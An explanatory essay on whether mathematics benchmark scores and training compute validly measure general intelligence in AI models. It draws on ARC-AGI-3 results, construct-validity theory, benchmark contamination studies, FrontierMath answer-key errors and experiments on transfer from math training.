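At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This was a surprise to ARC Prize, which had expected humans to remain more action-efficient than machines. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra appears to meet the efficiency half of that definition on these games.

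It doesn't meet the "any skill" half. ARC Prize says the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is complex and open-ended. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

Chollet's formula accounts for both priors and experience, but counting actions controls only for experience within a game. Astra has had an enormous amount of training before its first move, and Chollet wrote in 2019 that researchers should not use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Human players also bring years of experience, often including video games, but nobody has measured how this experience compares with Astra's training.

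Cost is another problem if the amount of computation matters. The 99.9% result cost about $340 a game, assuming the run covered all 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Whether ARC became another test to train for

Critics suspect that developers now train for ARC as they train for mathematics. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar games without seeing the hidden ones. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though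 his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the gain on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related worry that the benchmark tests skill at one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) questions even the high scores on ARC-AGI-1, because a model can produce the right grid without having learned a rule it can reuse on closely related problems.

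Chollet foresaw much of this, warning in 2019 that ARC might have shortcuts and that his hopes for it could prove completely wrong. His remedy was to keep test tasks secret, give each a different rule and keep adding new ones, so that memorising old answers would be useless. ARC Prize continues that policy by replacing versions as models master them, and presents each version as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people.

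This guards well against memorisation but only partly against practice. Chollet's guidelines call for a test that is ideally impossible to practise for, but the 25 public games show developers exactly what kind of game to build. Secret games can show that a model handles new examples of a familiar genre, but testing whether it can learn an unfamiliar kind of task requires a format its developers haven't seen. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems improving themselves, which would at least be a large change of format.

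## The view that any proxy needs a tested validity argument

Psychologists have long faced the kind of problem that ARC-AGI-3 raises, where it is unclear whether a score reflects learning or practice. They test qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or extraversion, so they have to show that their scores reflect those qualities. They call such a quality a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of it. On this view, anyone who uses mathematics or compute as a proxy for general intelligence should say what the proxy ought to predict, and then test whether it does.

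### Three accounts of validity

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what makes a measure valid.

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct, such as reasoning ability, gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations, which they called a nomological network. A theory of reasoning might predict that good reasoners solve logic puzzles, tend to have good working memory, and are no better than others at reading emotions. On their account, a reasoning test is valid if its scores fit those predictions.

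Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the argument that leads from a score to a particular interpretation and use. Each use therefore needs its own evidence. A high mathematics score might justify letting a model check engineering calculations but not letting it advise patients.

Denny Borsboom's 2004 account is the strictest. It requires that the quality being measured exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores, much as heat causes the liquid in a thermometer to rise. Training compute seems to fail this test whatever its correlations, because it helps produce a model's intelligence rather than resulting from it. Similarly, the number of cigarettes someone has smoked helps predict lung disease but doesn't diagnose it.

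### Freiesleben's case for the network

The philosopher Freiesleben thinks Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He says Borsboom's account asks too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers who study models' internals have found mechanisms for narrow abilities like addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben also thinks Messick and Kane say too little about what the construct is. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

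The network account also has a practical advantage when applied to AI models, because a researcher can easily run one more benchmark on the same model, while psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests.

Borsboom answers that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Among schoolchildren, shoe size rises with reading ability because both rise with age, but shoe size does not measure reading ability. Freiesleben replies that if a real cause exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. A stricter follower of Borsboom could say that people should stop claiming to measure abilities in models. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because such language helps people describe and predict what models do.

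Followers of Messick and Kane would answer that a proxy is valid only for a particular purpose. This seems right for mathematics and compute, because the five uses described earlier differ so much. Freiesleben accepts that the three accounts may complement each other, and that his own would need to draw on Messick's and Kane's when people use scores for legal or ethical decisions.

A weakness of the network account is that it offers no guidance on what to do when a prediction fails. Suppose a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, although the theory predicts that the two rise together. The tests may be bad, or the theory may not fit machines. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible, but if researchers always blame the test, no failed prediction can count against the theory.

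### How often benchmark designers check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how often benchmark designers offer such evidence. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these papers against a fixed set of questions.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
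| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks started from a widely agreed one. Test questions came entirely from easily obtained data in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and partly from such data in another 27.0%.

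Bean, Hafner and colleagues write in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, a popular account of the review, that about half the papers gave no clear definition. In the review itself, 22% gave no definition and another 37% gave a contested one. These percentages are approximate because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately. The review may also have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

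In their review, Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school word problems, as an example. They find it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics. They are less satisfied when people treat the scores as a measure of logical reasoning, and want a clearer account of how the two are related. Treating the scores as a measure of general intelligence requires an even larger inference.

### Whether the proxy covers the construct

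A measure can be accurate about one part of a construct and leave out the rest. Mathematics leaves out a good deal of general intelligence, and one definition of AGI lets us quantify how much.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at them. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results, and scores each out of 10, for a total of 100.

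| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but only 57% overall. It scored zero on long-term storage, which includes tasks such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. The mathematics test stops at calculus, so a model that proves new theorems gets no more credit than one that would pass a good school exam. Mathematics accounted for 6 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, so the mathematics and overall scores rose together, but the mathematics score was a poor guide to the overall score.

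Szegedy, one of the paper's co-authors, has argued that automating mathematics is a promising path to general AI. That view is consistent with the paper, since mathematics could be the best way to build a general reasoner and still be a small part of the test for one.

People have criticised the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still gets 9 points. He doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. That seems too low for a system with so many uses, but it shows how much the total depends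 on the formula.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total could mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile. They also warn that a strong ability can hide a missing one, as when a model that can't store new memories rereads a very long record of past work. They would probably say the same of the software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning during ARC-AGI-3.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the framework with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the ones a system fails. It adds that the framework covers a breadth of subjects but doesn't require skills to transfer to new conditions. Chollet would presumably object to this omission, since he sees generalising to unfamiliar tasks as the main point.

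### Agreement with the right measures

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out two requirements for a valid test. It should agree with other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different qualities (discriminant validity). They proposed measuring several qualities by several methods to separate the effect of the quality from the effect of the method.

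Suppose, across many models, a multiple-choice mathematics test correlates 0.6 with a written mathematics test and 0.9 with a multiple-choice history test. The first test would be measuring skill at multiple choice, or something else specific to that format, at least as much as mathematics.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They excluded eight benchmarks for saturation or formatting problems and compared how the rest ranked the models. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other. The different labels therefore don't show that the benchmarks measure different abilities.

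They also tested for an effect of format, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests). A shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified format only by whether another language model graded the benchmark, a shared subject no longer predicted agreement.

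BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is one example. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

A general ability that raised every score would also make reasoning and knowledge hard to separate, and Desai and colleagues did not remove its influence. This overlap could even be useful to someone looking for a proxy for general intelligence. Mathematics scores used as that proxy should agree with scores in law, writing and planning, and should depend little on the answer format or on how many similar problems the model saw in training.

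Agreement with other benchmarks isn't enough to show that a benchmark is valid, because hardly anyone has validated the benchmarks used for comparison. If two benchmarks share a flaw, their results may agree because of that flaw.

### Predicting work that nobody has tested

People usually want a proxy because they can't test everything. A firm that uses a reasoning score to pick a model for filling in tax forms is assuming that the score predicts how well the model will fill them in, and it should check that assumption.

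An average score is a poor tool for predicting whether a model will solve a particular problem. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME. Predicting from that average would give the model the same chance of solving a very easy problem from the competition as a very hard one.

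Their alternative is to rate what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, for things like logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds. In one puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

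The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Its ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 where 1 is perfect agreement.
2. The researchers ran 15 models on the questions and recorded which answers were right.
3. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demanded more on some other scale. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
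4. They trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether a particular model would answer it correctly.

The largest Llama 3.1 model answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly, which gave it an estimated ability of 4.3. If someone filled the test with copies of the hardest questions, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay the same.

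The researchers scored the predictions by how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would using the model's average score as the prediction for every question. The program scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. It therefore has real predictive power, but less as questions become less familiar. The new benchmarks were still tests, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary work.

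Two of the scales, which cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, raise a doubt about mathematics as a measure. They are included because familiar questions make a model look better than it is and long ones can make it look worse. Ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, but they need no more mathematical ability. Defenders of mathematics count accuracy over many steps as a strength of the test, while Zhou and colleagues treat much of it as a distortion. Both can be right, depending on whether the job involves long chains of steps.

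The profiles also suggest that the two proxies track different abilities. Bigger models mainly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and quantities. The reasoning models were also better at understanding other minds, but that result is based on only about 300 questions.

### People and machines as different populations

A comparison between two groups is fair only if the score means the same thing in both, so that test-takers with the same ability can expect the same score whichever group they belong to. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. A mathematics test written in English lacks this property if some pupils can't read English well, because they will score lower than pupils who can and are equally good at mathematics.

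Several assumptions behind tests designed for people do not hold for language models. As Bean and colleagues point out, the AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A person who can solve such a problem could usually manage larger numbers with a little patience, but a language model may not. Examiners also rarely ask people the same question in several wordings, but a small change of wording can affect a model's answer.

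Freiesleben adds that a model's training text may contain the test questions, in which case the score partly measures memory. A well-established IQ test therefore doesn't stay valid when a machine takes it, because its designers validated it for people, who have read far less text. For the same reason, researchers would have to test whether the strong link between mathematics and the general factor in English schoolchildren also holds for models.

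Freiesleben would still start from theories of human ability, so that a word like "reasoning" keeps its ordinary meaning, and revise those theories if models turn out to be different. Zhou and colleagues avoid part of the problem by estimating each model's abilities from its own answers alone, whereas factor analysis can give different results whenever researchers add new models to the sample.

Compute has a similar problem. Ruan and colleagues found that capability rises with training compute at a different rate in each model family, so the same number of FLOP can correspond to different levels of capability.

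Even within one population, proxies are less informative about extreme cases than they seem. Suppose a proxy and its target have a correlation r, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average. If the relationship is a straight line and the scores follow a bell curve, then:

expected target = r × proxy

residual spread = √(1 − r²)

If a proxy and its target have a correlation of 0.8, a system 3 standard deviations above average on the proxy is expected to be 2.4 above average on the target. The standard deviation around that expected value is √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. On an IQ-style scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a system with a proxy score of 145 has an expected target score of 136, and a 95% chance of a target score between about 118 and 154. The chance that its target score is at least as high as its proxy score is only 16%.

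The same figures show how reliable a ranking is. A system that is one standard deviation ahead of another on the proxy is better on the target about 83% of the time. With a lead of half a standard deviation, it is better 68% of the time.

This reasoning applies only to members of the population in which the correlation was measured. A pocket calculator is far more than 3 standard deviations above the average person at arithmetic, so by the formula it would be a genius. But the correlation was measured in people, in whom fast arithmetic usually goes with other abilities, so it can't be used to infer a calculator's general intelligence. Anyone applying it to language models would have to show that it holds for them too.

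### When developers aim at the score

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it their target. The example above helps explain why. A correlation of 0.8 means that the proxy shares 64% of its variance with intelligence. The other 36% comes from things such as familiarity with common problem types. A developer who improves only that familiarity could raise the score by 3 standard deviations without making the system any more intelligent, but the formula would still predict a gain of 2.4 standard deviations in intelligence.

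This can happen without anyone cheating. Bean and colleagues explain that when many researchers try to improve on one benchmark, the techniques that suit it survive, and the field gradually adapts to the test. When other researchers wrote new questions similar to GSM8K's, model scores dropped significantly, probably because of contamination.

One way to test a proxy is therefore to check whether gains hold up on new questions. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and suggest generating new ones with a program. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions, because companies sometimes train on material very similar to a test. Like ARC-AGI-3's secret games, these precautions detect memorised answers better than they detect practice on similar problems.

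Training compute is harder to inflate because every FLOP costs money, and developers have little reason to waste compute unless somebody rewards a large total. Commercial pressure mostly pushes them to get the same capability from less compute. Each time they succeed, a given number of FLOP corresponds to a more capable model, so compute can lose its meaning as a measure even if nobody tries to manipulate it.

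### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would avoid much of this argument by no longer trying to measure intelligence. They think intelligence tests for AI combine three assumptions, and they keep only generality, the aim of building systems that do many tasks well. They drop stability, the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and realism, the belief that intelligence is a real property behind the scores.

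Part of their evidence is that models' results on ARC-AGI differ a good deal from their results on LMArena, a ranking based on human preferences. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC-AGI score alone, but a weaker reason to doubt ARC-AGI as a test of intelligence, because people may prefer an answer for its style.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate stability with an engineer who designs a robot to play handball and badminton. It does well at both but fails at polo, which wasn't in the test. They define generality instead as a system's expected performance on a task drawn from everything it might face. This is very close to the ordinary meaning of general intelligence as competence across many tasks, and it has the advantage of not requiring proof that a hidden quality exists. But someone still has to decide which tasks to include and how much each should count. Dhar and colleagues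 ask for a diverse and representative sample, which raises the problem of coverage again.

They also argue that an average isn't enough, since one system might fail on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. So they give a second measure, based on how a system's successes are spread over levels of difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

generality = 1 / S

Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the share of tasks at that difficulty the system gets right, and h̄ is the average difficulty of its successes. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond has the same total success as one that solves half the tasks at every level up to 4. Their spreads are 0.82 and 1.63, so the first system is twice as general. This fits the intuition that a system is more dependable if it has mastered everything up to a clear limit.

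The measure is misleading when systems differ in total success. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 4 has a spread of 2.31. It can do everything that the system with a limit of 2 can do and much more, yet its generality score is only about a third as high. The formula is therefore useful only for comparing systems with similar overall success, and someone has to measure that first.

### Whether the standards are too strict

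A developer could object that requiring a tested validity argument suits psychology, which has had more than a century to refine its tests. By the time researchers had properly validated an AI benchmark, models might already score close to full marks on it, as happened with ARC-AGI-2. Buyers and regulators also have to make decisions in the meantime.

The objection has some force, but it applies to a stricter requirement than the reformers propose. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist. They ask designers to publish the list and explain what they skipped, which takes little time. They report that one academic who reviewed the study described the recommendations as, in some sense, "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper."

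Some of the checks also require little computing. Desai and colleagues' whole study took about 1,050 hours on NVIDIA's H200 chips, and they published the results. The designer of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and see which existing benchmarks give similar results. The study's findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so at least some conclusions hold for more than one generation of models.

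Rapid change also makes checking more necessary, because a correlation found in last year's models may not hold for this year's. The amount of evidence needed can depend on the decision. A rough check is enough for a buyer who can switch models next month, but a government that treats a score as proof of human-level intelligence needs much more.

Testing whether a proxy predicts performance at real work is the hardest check to speed up, because someone has to wait for the results. A buyer can run a trial for a few weeks, but a claim that a system has reached human-level generality has no earlier cases to compare it with, and faster testing can't supply them.

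## Whether mathematics scores carry over to other abilities

A mathematics score indicates general intelligence only if the score reflects mathematical ability and models with more mathematical ability are also better at other things. For the strongest models, the first condition has held fairly well. The evidence on the second is mixed, and whether it holds depends in large part on how the developer taught the model mathematics.

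### New versions of old questions

If a model may have seen a test's questions in training, researchers can test it on new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using a newly written set called GSM1k. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The drop tended to be larger for models more likely to generate GSM8K's text, which suggests contamination. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the worst-affected families could solve many of the new problems.

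GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, altered the old problems instead. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that scores fell on the new versions, and concluded that the models weren't genuinely reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models and found the conclusion premature. The 5,000 new questions come from only 100 problems, and 50 versions of one hard problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. When the analysis accounted for differences in difficulty between problems, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Even if no model's performance had really changed, about one in 20 would have shown a significant change by chance.

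The new versions also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of those in each question. A question containing 5, 12 and 300 scores 0.70 + 1.08 + 2.48 = 4.26, while one containing 8, 47 and 900 scores 5.53. After they allowed for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They argue that trouble with bigger sums isn't a failure of reasoning. That distinction matters for some uses of a model but not for others, such as totalling invoices.

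They also changed the prompts to look for causes. Rewording the worked examples didn't stop one small model, phi-2, from doing worse on the new versions, but asking it to write a Python program did, so its problem was probably arithmetic. Another, gemma-2b, recovered when the prompt told it to list the quantities before solving, which suggests it had been losing track of which number belonged to what. Only two models had declines for which they found no explanation except patterns learned from training data.

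This weakens the 2024 claim but does not show that the opposite is true. With only 100 original problems, a modest drop can easily fall short of statistical significance, and all the retested models had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Larger models from 2024 and 2025 do well on the altered questions. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) reports about 90% on GSM-Symbolic for DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o, and similar scores on GSM8K. Small models still have difficulty. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 52.9% on GSM-Symbolic, 70.7% after fine-tuning on ordinary worked solutions and 79.6% after training focused on the logical relations in each problem. All three versions scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. A high score in school mathematics is therefore less trustworthy from a small model than from a large one.

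### The Game of 24

An average can also hide a weakness in an elementary skill. In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) gave five chatbots 25 problems in each of four categories: basic arithmetic, more advanced operations such as logarithms, checking whether numbers are prime, and the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once. For 2, 4, 6 and 6, one answer is (6 + 2 − 4) × 6.

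Every model got at least 86% on basic arithmetic. On the Game of 24, OpenAI's o1 got 73% and the others all got less than half, with the lowest at 11%. The game uses only operations that the models had just performed correctly, but the player has to search for a combination that works. The most common mistake was to declare that no solution existed.

In June 2025 Rahman and Mishra tried three newer reasoning models, with a ban on writing code.

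| Model | Easier games | Harder games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% |
| OpenAI o3 | 85% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 32% |

They conclude that the models lack number sense, the feeling for factors and multiples that lets a person skip most of the possibilities. The test was small, and three of the 25 games in the harder set are listed twice. The ban on code also ruled out a very easy method. Four numbers allow at most 7,680 combinations (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways of placing brackets), which a short program can try almost instantly. These models are now more than a year old, and their successors presumably do better. But nobody could have guessed from o1's average of 90% over all 100 problems that it would fail more than a quarter of the number puzzles.

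### Errors in FrontierMath

A program can mark mathematics only if someone has supplied the right answers. Experts who rechecked a random sample of FrontierMath problems for Epoch AI found that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that, in the end, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 others, or 42% in total. The earlier human checks had evidently missed most of the errors.

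Suppose an answer key is wrong for 30% of the problems, the errors are spread evenly, and a wrong key never matches a model's answer. A model that can solve 90% of the problems scores 63%, and one that can solve 50% scores 35%. The order stays the same, but both models look weaker than they are, and even a perfect model can't score above 70%. The actual correction seems to have fit this pattern. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed mostly the same.

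The errors therefore had little effect on comparisons between models from the same month. They are a bigger problem for tracking progress, because part of any rise from an old score to a new one comes from the repairs. Even so, they can't explain much of the rise on Tier 4. Epoch AI changed or removed 19 of the 50 problems in that tier. If all 19 had been unanswerable, the launch score of about 5% would have been about 8% on a set without errors.

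Contamination is harder to rule out. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. A simple way to check whether this access had helped an OpenAI model would be to compare its scores on those 50 with its scores on the rest.

### Final answers and proofs

Even an answer key with no errors checks only the final answer, and mathematicians also need the argument for it. On FrontierMath, a model can reason at length and run Python, but it submits a short program that returns its answer and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

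A group of mathematicians set up First Proof to test for that. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes its second batch, in which four AI systems attempted ten research-level problems. Paid experts graded the proofs, counting one as basically correct if a journal would accept it with minor revisions. The best system got six or seven right, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five. The scores are ranges because some proofs were borderline, a problem that tests with numerical answers avoid.

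The best system was built around the same ChatGPT model that ranked behind it when used alone. Its designers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University let the model consult a "council" of other language models when it got stuck, which apparently helped it solve about two more problems. Some attempts cost almost $1,000 and still produced a wrong answer. A proof score can therefore depend on how models are combined and how much money is spent, as well as on one model's ability.

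Very high scores also fall when the problems get harder. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, requiring a formal proof in Lean and allowing $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had come close to full marks on Tier 4, solved two of them (3%). People and AI systems have made more progress since then, and Epoch AI listed 17 of the problems as solved in late October. An average mathematician would probably not have solved any of the 68, so the 3% score is little evidence of weak ability.

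Mathematicians' use of these systems is further evidence that the ability is real. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, compared with 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of that rise may be because researchers now disclose their use of AI more often. Still, they would have little reason to credit a system that had only memorised a test.

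### Training a model on mathematics alone

None of this shows that mathematical ability brings other abilities with it. The best way to find out is to teach a model only mathematics and then test its other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) audited more than 20 open models that other developers had tuned for reasoning, then ran this experiment.

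They used three groups of four benchmarks:

- Mathematics: two years of the AIME, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.
- Other reasoning: science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and medicine (HeadQA).
- Non-reasoning: conversation (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions (IFEval) and spotting invented facts (HaluEval).

To measure how far gains in mathematics carried over, they defined a Transferability Index:

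relative gain = (new score − base score) / base score

Transferability Index = 100 × average relative gain in the other group / average relative gain in mathematics

The index is positive if the model improved in the other group along with mathematics, and negative if it got worse there. In the audit, models tuned with reinforcement learning consistently had a higher index than those given supervised fine-tuning, many of which got worse at the non-reasoning tasks. But the audited models also differed in their starting points and training data, so the audit alone can't show that the training method caused the difference.

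The researchers therefore trained one starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in different ways on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they had a larger model write solutions and trained the smaller model to imitate those with correct answers, a form of distillation. They trained one version on solutions with long working and another on solutions written with the larger model's thinking mode off. For reinforcement learning, they gave the model only the problems and rewarded correct answers.

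| Benchmark | Base | Fine-tuned, thinking | Fine-tuned, no thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
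| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The reinforcement-learning model improved on all twelve benchmarks, although its training contained only mathematics. The version fine-tuned on long working is more worrying for anyone using mathematics as a proxy for general ability. It averaged 49.8% on mathematics, close to the reinforcement-learning model's 53.8%, but on the non-reasoning tasks it averaged 21.1% against 53.2%. It had also become much worse at ordinary tasks than it was before it learned the mathematics.

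Huan and colleagues compared each trained model's choice of tokens with the base model's preferences. When asked for a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning model departed from the base model's ranking on 14 tokens. The fine-tuned model did so on 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Hmm" that belong in the working for a hard problem. It had apparently learned a style of writing along with the mathematics and was using it everywhere. It scored 2.3% on HaluEval, where most answers are a plain yes or no. That is far below guessing, so the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form.

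### Recalculating the transfer

The reinforcement-learning model has a Transferability Index of 29.3% for non-reasoning tasks, which appears to be solid evidence of transfer. Its relative gains in mathematics were 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, an average of 1.76. On the non-reasoning tasks they were 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, an average of 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by 1.76 gives the index, allowing for rounding.

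Nearly all of the index comes from CoQA, where the model's score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 1.82. This gain is large because the starting score was low. The same 18-point rise from a base of 60 would be a relative gain of only 0.3. The average relative gain on the other three tasks is 0.08, and without CoQA the index falls to about 5%.

The result for other reasoning has the same weakness. The index is 84% by the published formula but 15% without ACPBench, where the model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. That rise probably has little to do with mathematics, because the version fine-tuned without thinking gained even more on ACPBench, though its mathematics average rose by less than five points. Most likely the base model couldn't answer the planning questions in the required format, and any kind of further training fixed that.

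The paper prints 79.6% for this index instead of 84%. The printed figure is roughly what one gets by dividing the gains in percentage points (20.8 by 26.2). The paper also prints an average of 60.0 for the model on other reasoning, when the four scores average 51.0. These errors don't change the direction of the results. A more serious problem is that a model can get a higher index by learning less mathematics. The version fine-tuned without thinking has a published index of 741.5% for other reasoning, mainly because the index divides by its small mathematics gain.

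The raw scores are easier to interpret. Excluding the two benchmarks with very low starting scores, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores by 15 points in science, 11 in programming, 3 in medicine and 1 to 6 on the non-reasoning tasks. These gains came from training on mathematics alone and were largest in subjects that resemble it. But this was one experiment on one medium-sized model.

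### Five ways of teaching mathematics

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five training strategies, using both models they trained and models others had released. Their general tests covered logic puzzles, science, common sense and similar reasoning. For the strategies without long chains of reasoning, they compared each model with a counterpart that had the same general training but no added mathematics. The averages and counts below come from their scores on eight general tests.

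| Mathematical training | Starting model | GSM8K | General average | General tests improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pre-training on mathematical text (DeepSeekMath) | DeepSeek-Coder | 48.8 → 66.7 | 37.2 → 39.3 | 6 |
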